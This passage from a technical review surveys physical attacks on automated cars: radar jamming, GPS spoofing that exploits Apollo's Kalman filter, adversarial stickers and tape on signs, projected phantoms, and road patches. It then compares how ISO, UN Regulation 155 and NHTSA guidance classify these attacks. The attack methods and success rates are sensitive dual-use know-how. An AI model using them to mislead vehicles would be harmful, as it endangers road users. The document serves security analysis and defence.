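Many automotive radars measure delay by transmitting a radio wave whose frequency changes steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing wave is at a different frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay and therefore the distance. An attacker can jam the receiver with noise in the same band or imitate the changing wave. The researchers parked the Tesla two to three metres from a cart of instruments, and the dashboard displayed the cart as a car. The displayed car disappeared whenever they turned on the jammer and returned when they turned it off. An imitation signal sometimes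 changed the displayed car's distance, but the researchers did not gain steady control of that distance.

The radar test shows that a production car could lose track of an object without any driver input. The Tesla was stationary throughout, so the test does not show how it would have behaved at speed. The test also used expensive laboratory equipment, unlike the camera attacks, which used a laser pointer and lamps.

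Sound can interfere with inertial sensors through their casing. Many gyroscopes contain a tiny vibrating part whose movement changes when the vehicle turns, and sound near the part's natural frequency can shake it in a similar way. Yan and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both cite an experiment in which loud sound falsified a drone's gyroscope readings, which could make the drone crash. None of the five main studies from these years tried this on a car, where the sensor is behind bodywork and other sensors can correct its errors.

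### Counterfeit satellite signals

Satellite signals travel one way, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes a GNSS receiver's apparent distance to a satellite by the full 30 metres that light travels in that time. Civilian GPS signals carried no authentication, so a receiver that locked onto stronger imitations would calculate whatever position the attacker chose.

Satellite spoofing was already happening outside laboratories. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. Automated cars seemed better protected because they combine satellite positions with inertial readings and LiDAR scans matched to a map. Shen and colleagues tested that protection in Apollo's positioning software, which Baidu had reported as accurate to about 5 cm.

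The software uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that weights each reading by how uncertain it is. In one dimension,

weight = P / (P + R)

new position = predicted position + weight × (reading − predicted position)

where *P* is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and *R* that of the reading. The filter also discards outliers, typically any reading for which the squared difference from the prediction, divided by *P* + *R*, exceeds about 3.84.

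If a satellite reading is uncertain by 10 cm and the car's own prediction by 5 cm, the filter gives the reading a weight of 0.2 and rejects any reading more than 22 cm from the prediction. One false reading can then shift the estimated position by at most 4 cm. If the prediction is instead uncertain by 20 cm, the weight rises to 0.8 and the limit to 44 cm, so one false reading can shift the estimated position by up to 35 cm.

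Between two satellite readings, Apollo makes about five LiDAR corrections, which usually pull the position estimate back. When the LiDAR match is also uncertain, these corrections are too weak and the error can grow. Eventually the correct LiDAR positions differ so much from the estimate that the filter discards them as outliers, and the false satellite signal dominates the estimate.

On a recorded drive in California, the most damaging ten-second attack the researchers could find moved the position estimate by less than 0.9 metres in 76% of the periods they tried and by more than two metres in 14%. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the shift never reached 8 cm.

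An attacker cannot see when the filter is uncertain, but can follow the car, introduce a small spoofing error and watch for an unusual drift before increasing the error. The car moves in the opposite direction to the error, so if its estimated position shifts to the right, it steers to the left. On a local road, a deviation of about 0.9 metres takes the car off the carriageway, and one of 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

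Given two minutes and the settings that worked best for each of six recorded drives, this method succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to send the car off the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to send it into oncoming traffic. When the researchers chose settings from other recordings, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%, which is a fairer guide to what an attacker could expect. Fusion did stop most crude spoofing, as random false positions succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts on the Californian drive.

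Shen and colleagues tested their attack on recordings and in a simulator rather than on a real car on a road, because of the cost and the laws on GPS transmissions. In the simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The attacker has to know the target's position to within centimetres while driving behind it. The researchers could not test other companies' software and left open whether Waymo's cars had the same weakness.

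A receiver can detect a counterfeit satellite signal by checking for a sudden rise in signal strength, or by using several antennas to test whether all the signals come from the same direction. But a careful attacker can match the expected strength, and one with more advanced equipment can defeat some direction checks. Digital signatures would prevent an attacker from inventing a signal, but not from recording a genuine one and retransmitting it with a delay.

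Another check compares the position estimate with the lane markings. If the estimate places the car in the middle of its lane while a camera shows it crossing the line, one of them is wrong. Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its camera, and its perception software looked for obstacles without checking whether the car was still in its lane. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) later explored lane detection as a defence. The check has to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker can target the camera too. Even after detecting an attack, the car lacks a reliable position, so it may be unable to find the hard shoulder and may stop in a motorway lane instead.

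### Why blinding is easier to notice than deception

An overloaded sensor usually produces data that look wrong, such as a white camera image or a LiDAR sector that is suddenly empty where there should be road and buildings. Blockage detection checks for such signs, for example by measuring contrast or looking for the expected reflections from the ground. It is mainly meant to find dirt, ice and water, but it can work just as well when the cause is a laser or a piece of tape.

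Shin and colleagues considered saturation easy to detect, but they found no function in their LiDAR that reported it. The ultrasonic sensors that raised their thresholds were worse, because they responded to interference by reporting that the way was clear. A sensor that cannot measure should report that it has no reading, so that the planner does not mistake missing data for an empty road.

Blockage detection may also miss a brief flash or a small blinded patch, and it cannot distinguish deliberate causes from accidental ones. The obvious response to a detected blockage is to slow down and pull over, but Shin and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous on a crowded road. This response also means that an attacker who only wants to stop the car does not need to avoid detection.

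A well-made false echo has the shape and timing of a real one, and a counterfeit satellite signal gives a plausible position. The sensor keeps returning data of normal quality, so blockage detection does not reveal the attack. The car can detect it only if the data contradict something else, such as another sensor's data or the way solid objects block light. The car can also make its own signal harder to imitate.

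Petit and Shin proposed several such changes for LiDAR, each with a cost.

| Change | Benefit | Cost | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the timing of pulses | The attacker cannot predict the next pulse | Small if the variation is slight | A late copy of a pulse that the attacker has already received |
| Skip some pulses and check for echoes | An echo without a pulse reveals interference | A few missing points | An attacker who replies only to real pulses |
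| Measure each point several times | Random noise gives inconsistent distances | Four measurements cut 50 scans a second to 12.5 | False echoes that keep in step with the sensor |
| Shorten the wait for echoes | Less time in which a false echo counts | Half the wait means half the range | An attacker who drives close to the car |
| Narrow the receiver's field of view | A smaller blinded sector and fewer false points | Lower sensitivity | Light from within the remaining angle |
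| Give each pulse a random shape | The sensor can reject echoes of the wrong shape | More complex electronics | A late copy with the right shape |

Randomizing the timing and shape of pulses works against phantom objects that are closer than the attacker, which are the most urgent for the planner. An attacker near the road ahead could still use delayed copies of the pulses to create phantom objects farther away. Neither change prevents blinding, because a saturated receiver cannot measure any echo.

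Cao and colleagues recommended sensor fusion because it adds another obstacle for attackers, but they noted that it depends on most of the sensors working correctly. The tests on cameras, radar and ultrasound suggest that an attacker could disturb more than one sensor, although nobody in these five studies attacked several kinds at the same time on one moving car.

The LiDARs in these experiments are now old. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists random pulse timing for most of the newer sensors it compares but for none of the three Velodyne models, which include the VLP-16 that Shin and Cao attacked. Researchers retested newer sensors and complete driving systems from 2023 onwards, so the success rates from 2015 to 2020 apply to the equipment of those years.

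## Altered signs, road markings and placed objects, 2017 to 2022

Altering objects beside the road requires no transmitter or good timing, unlike spoofing a sensor. A sticker on a sign keeps working after the attacker has left and affects every passing car whose software makes the same mistake. The method exploits the neural networks that interpret camera images. By 2013 researchers knew that a small, calculated change to a picture could make a network label it wrongly, and they called such a picture an adversarial example.

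Most early adversarial examples were digital files, in which an attacker can set every pixel. As a car approaches a real sign, its camera records the sign at many sizes and angles and in varying light. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether an altered sign would still deceive a network under those conditions.

### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered images were no cause for concern in object detection. They altered photographs of stop signs to deceive YOLO, a widely used detector (a network that both locates and labels objects in a picture), then printed them on office paper and photographed them again. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the ordinary signs and 29% of those altered by one of the stronger methods. From 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration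 had lost almost all its effect, but the longer distance is a weak test because YOLO also missed most of the ordinary signs. One pattern, designed for a different network, worked better from farther away.

The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

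They had calculated each alteration for a single picture. Two other papers from the same month changed the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for a whole range of views at once. It searches for the altered object *x′* that gives the highest value of

E [ log P(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − λ × d(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ], with *t* drawn from *T*

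In this formula, *x* is the original object and *y* is the wrong label that the attacker wants. Each *t* is one view of the object, with its own distance, angle and light, and *T* is the full range of views. P is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label in that view, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and E is the average over views drawn at random from *T*. The attacker wants the pattern that deceives the network best on average across all the views, with a penalty, scaled by λ, for being conspicuous.

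The logarithm heavily penalizes patterns that work from only one viewpoint. A pattern that produces the wrong label with a probability of 99% in one view and 1% in nine others has an average log-probability of about −4.1. A pattern that reaches 60% in all ten views scores about −0.5, so the method ranks it higher, although its probability never reaches 99% in any view.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. It also labelled a baseball designed to look like an espresso to the classifier as an espresso in 59 out of 100. An object generally needs a larger change to fool a classifier from a wider range of views, so a pattern that works throughout a car's approach is likely to be visible.

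In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied a similar average to real stop signs. They used photographs taken in varied conditions as well as computer-generated views, confined the changes to patches that resembled graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. With one set of black and white stickers on the sign, the network classified it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away. When the team filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), the network misclassified it in 84.8% of the sampled frames, enough to win the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had relied on.

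But this network was a classifier, which labels a picture of a single object, and the researchers had cropped every frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the network gave the intended speed limit in 70% of cases on average.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both found the signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that cropping each frame to the edges of the sign and resizing it, as had been done for the classifier, removes most of the variation in distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely draws it exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage in a slightly different position each time. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings,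 and it has more pixels to work with. Each YOLO prediction drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the classifier.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet deceived a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. About two months later, in December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry presented their own method in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. It deceived both detectors and worked on physical objects, although it needed large changes. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their method could attack YOLO. Attackers could treat the shifting box as one more variation to average over. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), researchers extended expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN by including the boxes that the detector proposes.

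By the end of 2017 both sides accepted that such patterns exist. It was still unclear how much they would affect an automated car, because these tests all ran an isolated network on photographs or video. When a car was moving, a person drove it and the network had no control over it. Even if the network misread a frame, an automated car might still have stopped at the junction, because tracking software or a map of known stop signs might have corrected the error.

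Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still call adversarial examples a huge risk to automated driving. They describe the changes as imperceptible to human eyes, which is true of many digital examples but not of stickers on signs. As Eykholt and colleagues pointed out, a change that small may not register on a camera either. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) noted that an attacker who targets signs has to alter each one individually, and that people can see the result. It proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the signs untouched but affects only one car.

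### Stickers, tape and projected images on production cars

From 2019 onwards, tests on production cars went further, because the car's own software steered, accelerated or braked. All of these tests involved driver assistance that a person has to supervise.

These tests also let engineers distinguish perception errors, in which the system's model of the road is wrong, from planning errors, in which the model is accurate but the system still does the wrong thing. To tell which occurred, an engineer can ask whether the planner would have behaved properly if it had received a correct description of the scene.

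In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla and to create a false one. The lab could hide a real line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this attack. Creating a false line was easier. The lab put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and a Tesla in Autosteer mode treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

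The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. If so, that training may have made the network more likely to accept a few marks as a line. The lab criticised the car's steering decision as well as its detection of the false line. The car steered using only the lane lines its camera detected, and software that recognised where this lane led could have prevented the car from following it.

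Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. This argument depends on the driver noticing in time, and it does not apply to a car without a driver.

In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of speed limit signs using a Tesla Model S and a Model X from 2016, with cameras supplied by Mobileye. The researchers began with optimised stickers on a 35 mph sign and gradually removed them. They found that a single strip of black tape on the 3 made the camera read 85, and many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. When the researchers drove past it, the cruise control adopted the false limit and the car began to accelerate. They braked well before it reached 85 mph.

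A car at 85 mph has almost six times the kinetic energy of the same car at 35 mph and needs almost six times the distance to brake. But the attack made the car speed up only if the driver switched on the cruise control in a particular way, and only with an early version of that feature. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear to make the mistake, although McAfee's tests of it were very limited. Researchers later tested commercial sign recognition again, with newer cars.

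The car made a perception error when it misread the sign, and a decision error when it accepted a limit of 85 mph on a 35 mph road. Checking the reading against mapped speed limits could catch the second error. Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were adding maps with speed limits, and quoted a McAfee researcher who thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars became truly autonomous.

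In *Phantom of the ADAS*, also published in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used light instead of tape. On a closed road, they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road surface in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a second test, in which the team hid a stop sign in half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television that stood in for a roadside billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The team's project page gives the stop sign's duration as 125 milliseconds.

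Besides cameras, the Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but a projected pedestrian has no depth for them to measure. Nassi and colleagues believe the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked because one sensor had detected a person. If they are right, both the camera's error and the rule for resolving conflicts between sensors contributed to the braking. Requiring radar confirmation would have prevented this stop, but it could also make the car miss real objects. That requirement would not have helped much with the stop sign, because radar cannot read signs and a billboard is a solid object.

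The researchers proposed a different check, which uses only the camera image. Four small neural networks assess the light on a detected object, its surroundings, its surface and its apparent depth, and their combined score separates real objects from projections. The check recognised 99.4% of its targets with no false alarms, but this was a test of the image-processing software, not of a car that relied on it. A projection also has an advantage for an attacker because it leaves nothing at the scene. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, published in January 2020, noted that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild.

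### A dirty patch on the road

Tesla assumed in its reply to the Tencent researchers that a driver has time to intervene. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Dirty Road Can Attack* on OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. They counted an attack as successful only if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average driver's reaction time.

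The attack used a printed road patch with grey marks that resembled dirt. The real lane lines continued across the patch, so the lane looked unchanged to a person, but the network detected a bend to one side.

OpenPilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, so even a very large error in one frame moves a car travelling at 72 km/h sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. To steer the car off course, errors have to accumulate over many frames. Each error also changes the next frame, because after the car turns slightly, its camera views the patch from a different position. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's movement while they optimised the pattern.

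They compared this method with two simpler ones. With a patch 12 metres long, their attack succeeded in 66% of scenarios, painted false lane lines succeeded in 2.5%, and expectation over transformation applied to a single frame never succeeded. At 36 metres, their attack succeeded in every scenario, the false lane lines in 54% and the single-frame method in 50%. The poor result for short painted lines helps to explain the Tencent test, in which the stickers were at a junction with no real lane lines for the system to detect instead.

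No single test covered the whole attack. The researchers ran four, each with a different part of it simulated.

| Test | Real parts | Simulated parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios based on recorded drives | Camera footage and lane software | The patch and the car's response to it | Car left its lane in at least 97.5% of scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale | Printed patch, camera and lane software | The car's movement | Software steered 24.5° to the left, close to the planned 23.4° |
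| Driving simulator | OpenPilot software | Road, patch and car | Car hit a barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run |
| Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h | Car, its safety features and cardboard obstacles beside the lane | The patch, replaced by false lane data fed into the software | Car hit the boxes in all 10 runs, and in none of 10 runs without the attack |

The Camry's automatic emergency braking did not engage in any of the ten collisions. Its collision warning sounded in five, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, which is too late for most drivers to react. Sato and colleagues attributed this to cautious settings that prevent false alarms. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a concrete barrier or a lorry might have produced a stronger response.

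Together, the tests are good evidence that lane errors of this size would take a car out of its lane before an average driver could react, but weaker evidence that a real patch would cause those errors at speed, because nobody drove a real car over one. The patches in the main tests were also large, 24 to 36 metres long and 5.4 metres wide, which is wider than a standard lane. Most drivers might still ignore one, since fewer than a quarter of the 100 people surveyed said they would have taken over before the attack began to work.

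The team tried five standard filters on the camera image, but any setting that left normal driving unaffected also left the attack with a success rate of at least 99%. Checking the detected lane against another source of information is more promising. OpenPilot's lane centring relied on the camera, but many driverless cars also use a map, and a bent lane line would not match the map unless the attacker had also falsified the car's position.

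### One object that camera and LiDAR both miss

A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so LiDAR can still measure an object that the camera has misread. Many researchers therefore regarded sensor fusion as a general defence, assuming that an attacker could not deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that assumption with a single object. They altered its shape, which changes both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections.

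The team started from digital models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted the surface until the fusion software no longer detected them. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken. They tested three types of object in 100 recorded road scenes, using the fusion software of Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. An object optimised against one fusion method also went undetected by the others in about 75% of attempts.

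They then 3D-printed the objects. In a test with a vehicle-mounted LiDAR, the detection software missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, the camera and LiDAR software both missed it at 85% to 90% of the 20 positions tested. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

The physical tests therefore showed that the sensors can miss an object, but the collisions happened only in simulation. The result still undermines the argument that two independent sensors will rarely fail together, because a single object can cause both to miss it.

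Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the fusion software completely. Anyone can download Apollo, and they argued that an attacker could buy or rent a car and work out how its software operates. That is harder with a driverless taxi, which is not for sale and can be hired only for a ride. The study also covered fusion of only two kinds of sensor. A separate emergency brake that uses radar might still react, although the researchers noted that such systems often fail and that a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. The severity of a crash also depends on the object, since hitting a hollow plastic cone would do far less damage than hitting something heavy.

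### Real objects and needless stops

An attacker can also use an ordinary object without disguising it. The simplest example is debris in the lane, which a car may not detect in time because of the normal limits of its sensors. A piece of timber 20 centimetres high covers only about 0.11 degrees of a sensor's vertical field of view at 100 metres. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they could all miss the timber until the car is about 57 metres away. Braking hard from 100 km/h takes about 56 metres on a dry road, which leaves almost no time to confirm the detection. The calculation is the same for timber that fell off a lorry. If the car does detect the timber and stops, it has behaved correctly, but the attacker has still blocked the road for it and for human drivers.

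Some planners also stop when the lane is clear. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes dumped beside the road, that make an overcautious planner stop or otherwise fail to complete its trip. The paper calls this weakness semantic denial of service. The software is still running and the sensors work, but the planning rules are too conservative for the scene. Roadside boxes can hold up a car much as the false laser obstacle did at the green light, but without any false data.

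The researchers built PlanFuzz to find such weaknesses. It searches for scenes in which a planner makes an unjustified decision, guided by a measure of how close the planner is to making one. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from open-source driving systems, with no false positives. The researchers examined the consequences in simulation and with data recorded from real vehicles. The results show that the flaws exist in those planners, but not how often a commercial car would stop for a pile of boxes. The researchers expected the problem to be widespread because developers would generally rather a car be too cautious than not cautious enough.

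The defences against altered signs help little here because the boxes are real. A better-trained network would still detect them, and a second sensor would confirm their position. The planner itself has to change, which brings new risks. If it gives less room to everything beside the road, the vehicle will make fewer needless stops but will also pass closer to a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. If it gives less room only to boxes, safety depends on the network labelling objects correctly, and the vehicle could hit a crouching child mistaken for a box.

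A needless stop is usually less dangerous than hitting an obstacle, though it could be serious on a fast road or a level crossing. It is also far easier to cause. Making a cone that neither camera nor LiDAR detected took optimisation software and a 3D printer, whereas people later stranded robotaxis with ordinary traffic cones.

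## How standards classify physical attacks, 2016 to 2025

Roadside boxes, a projected pedestrian and tape on a sign can all make a car behave wrongly. Different engineers may have to deal with them, however, because faults, performance limits and attacks each have their own standard. How a document classifies an act therefore affects who analyses it and, where the document is law, whether an authority can refuse to approve a car because nobody analysed that act.

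*Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) gives a timeline of the main documents. ISO 26262, which covers faults, was published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. SAE International published a cybersecurity guideline in 2016, which ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*) replaced in 2021. The UN's regulation on vehicle cybersecurity also dates from 2021, and ISO 21448, which covers performance limits, followed in 2022. The ISO standards are voluntary, but ISO/SAE 21434 is becoming a requirement in practice because regulators and customers expect it.

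### Faults, performance limits and attacks in the ISO standards

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, but not how well those systems perform when they work as designed. A camera that returns a white image because someone shines a lamp into it has not malfunctioned, so the standard does not cover the attack.

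Some of the standard's methods are still useful for analysing attacks. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. The comparison can't detect an event that shifts both readings by a similar amount, so engineers have to look for such common causes. The 3D-printed cone that camera and LiDAR software both missed in 2021 is a similar problem, although no part had failed.

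The 2018 edition added references to cybersecurity. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, pointed out that the standard's safety culture requirements include effective communication with related disciplines. An annex describes where safety and security work might meet, but its guidance is not mandatory. Safety engineers therefore have to talk to their security colleagues but do not have to analyse attacks themselves.

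ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers hazards caused by gaps in a system's specification or by limits on its performance, at automation levels 1 to 5. Such a limit does harm only when something in the scene triggers it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a Level 2 system.

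The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. Its definition of misuse also leaves out any use intended to cause harm. These exclusions make sense for a car's user but are hard to apply to a stranger. Someone who tapes over part of a speed limit sign is not using the car, so the taping is not misuse and does not clearly count as feature abuse. In a 2019 forerunner of the standard, ISO described feature abuse as intentional alteration of the system's operation, which fits an owner who disables driver monitoring better than a passer-by who tapes over a sign.

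The introduction to ISO 21448 contains a table that matches causes of hazards to standards, and the tape fits two of its rows. One row assigns effects from the vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", to ISO 21448 and several other standards, and another assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. A revision may not settle which standard applies, because the scope listed for the working draft that ISO began studying in July 2026 has the same exclusions.

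ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attack most broadly, as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat, without mentioning networks or software. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A camera that saturates in bright light has such a characteristic even though it has no defect.

To analyse an attack under this standard, an engineer identifies something worth protecting, the property it could lose and the harm that would follow. Two attacks on sensors fit these definitions easily. If a lamp blinds a camera, the image loses its availability and the car may hit the vehicle ahead. If a laser creates a false LiDAR echo, the distance data lose their integrity and the car may brake unnecessarily.

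An altered road sign is harder to classify under the standard, which covers electronic systems in the vehicle, including their components and interfaces, but not systems outside it, such as the operator's servers. The sign is neither electronic nor part of the vehicle, but the neural network that misreads it is inside the vehicle, and its tendency to misread is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. An analyst who starts from the neural network can include the altered sign, while one who starts from a list of the car's ports and radio links could easily miss it.

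### Standards for the whole automated vehicle

Three other documents do not divide hazards by cause in the same way. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance and leaves the details of security to other standards. The argument covers the whole vehicle, so a developer has to consider a car stranded in traffic whether a fault or a prankster stopped it.

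ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems and includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. It grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by about a dozen manufacturers and suppliers. *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, interprets the white paper as security specialists' case that their work can fit into the industry's established safety discipline. The post also describes it as surprising that the white paper lists an emergency stop among its minimal-risk manoeuvres. That choice matters if an attacker can trigger the stop. University of York guidance warns that an attacker could use falsified data to apply a vehicle's emergency brake at a chosen moment, and that stopping in the middle of a junction could be hazardous.

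ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety risks from AI components in road vehicles, including wrong outputs from a component that has no fault. It is relevant to attacks that use stickers or tape because these cause a neural network to make an error. It overlaps with ISO 21448, which already covers the shortcomings of AI-based algorithms. Neither document replaces a security analysis.

### Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155

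Manufacturers can choose whether to follow an ISO standard, but they cannot sell a new type of car in the European Union without meeting *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Annex 5 lists threats in Part A and mitigations for the vehicle in Part B. The manufacturer must assess every threat in Part A "as well as any other relevant risk", and the approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done so. The authority or its testing service also tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high.

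The table shows the entries closest to physical attacks, in the version in force from 10 January 2025.

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Fit with a physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages from an impersonator, including satellite positioning | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature to verify |
| 11.1 | Malicious messages on the internal network, such as CAN | Consider measures to detect them | Good, but detection is only recommended |
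| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor for cameras and LiDAR |
| 18.3 | Devices in the diagnostic port | Security controls on external interfaces | Good |
| 24.1 | Flooding the internal network | Detect the attack and recover from it | Good, though a driverless car still has to brake during the recovery |
| 32.1 | Added hardware, replaced sensors or manipulated sensor readings | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Good for tampering with the car, poor for acts from the street |

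Part B requires most of these mitigations but says only that manufacturers "should" consider the one for CAN messages. Even so, if a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another that works, and a separate clause requires measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks in general. A manufacturer could therefore decide against intrusion detection on the CAN wiring, but it would have to protect the brakes some other way. The annex is stricter about malicious diagnostic messages, because it requires the vehicle to authenticate the diagnostic messages it receives.

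Entry 16.3 is the hardest to interpret. "Short range wireless" may describe both the systems and the sensors, in which case the entry covers tyre-pressure sensors that report by radio but not cameras. Or it may describe only the systems, in which case the entry covers interference with any sensor. The context supports the narrower reading, because the entry belongs to a group about the vehicle's connectivity, alongside remote keys and telematics. Its mitigation is also to secure systems that have remote access, and access controls cannot stop light from entering a camera lens.

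Entry 32.1 is a better basis for including sensor attacks, because it gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet changes what the sensor measures but leaves the sensor intact, much as a lamp shone at a camera does. However, Part B repeats only the example of added hardware, and its mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access to the car, which someone using a laser from the pavement does not need.

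UNECE notes that comparing data from different sources could counter attacks on sensors, but lists this mitigation under the threat of falsified driving data, such as mileage and speed. It is the mitigation in the annex that best suits sensor attacks, and fusion and map checks rely on the same idea. The annex only suggests the comparison and does not connect it with interference from outside the car.

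Annex 5 does not mention cameras, LiDAR, radar or road signs by name, and it has no entry for blocking a vehicle. Manufacturers must also assess relevant risks that the annex does not list. But an authority can easily check whether an assessment covers a listed threat, whereas it has to argue that an unlisted one is relevant. Regulators have since considered changes to the annex.

### Sensor attacks in the US guidance of 2022

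The American guidance is far more explicit about sensors. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration advises manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, road sign modification, jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar, camera blinding, and deliberately triggered false positives in machine learning (recommendation G.6). It cites the research behind each item, including Petit's camera tests, McAfee's altered speed limit sign and Tencent's stickers on the road.

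NHTSA calls the manipulation of sensor data "an emerging area of cybersecurity", so it counts an altered road sign as a cybersecurity risk even though the attacker never touches the car or sends it a message. Its Recommendation G.6 does not name a defence against attacks of this kind. The next recommendation is that manufacturers should remove unreasonable risks to safety-critical systems or reduce them to an acceptable level.

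NHTSA broadened the recommendation by changing "or" to "and" in the draft's list of attacks. A trucking association had objected that "or" might lead a manufacturer to think it could choose one attack and ignore the others, and NHTSA agreed in the notice that accompanied the final version.

Other commenters wanted separate treatment for vehicles with an ADS. NHTSA declined because the technical sources of vulnerability were unlikely to differ substantially, but added that society might tolerate much less cybersecurity risk from such vehicles. This reasoning is reasonable for a weakness in CAN, which is the same whether a person or an ADS is driving, but less convincing for sensors, because the driver of an ordinary car can still see when its camera is blinded.

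The guidance is voluntary. It does not refer to Regulation 155, because the United States is not a party to the agreement behind that regulation and does not approve vehicle types before sale. A manufacturer that sells in both markets is therefore bound only by the European list, which barely mentions sensors, although the American list covers them well.

### Six acts and the documents that cover them

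The table below applies the wording of these documents to six cases. Several entries depend on interpretations of the definitions that another engineer might not share.

| Case | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | Regulation 155, Annex 5 | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud splashed on a lens | Only if a part fails, such as the lens washer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Light aimed at a camera | No | Glare, yes; an attack, no | Yes | Unclear (16.3 or 32.1) | Yes, by name |
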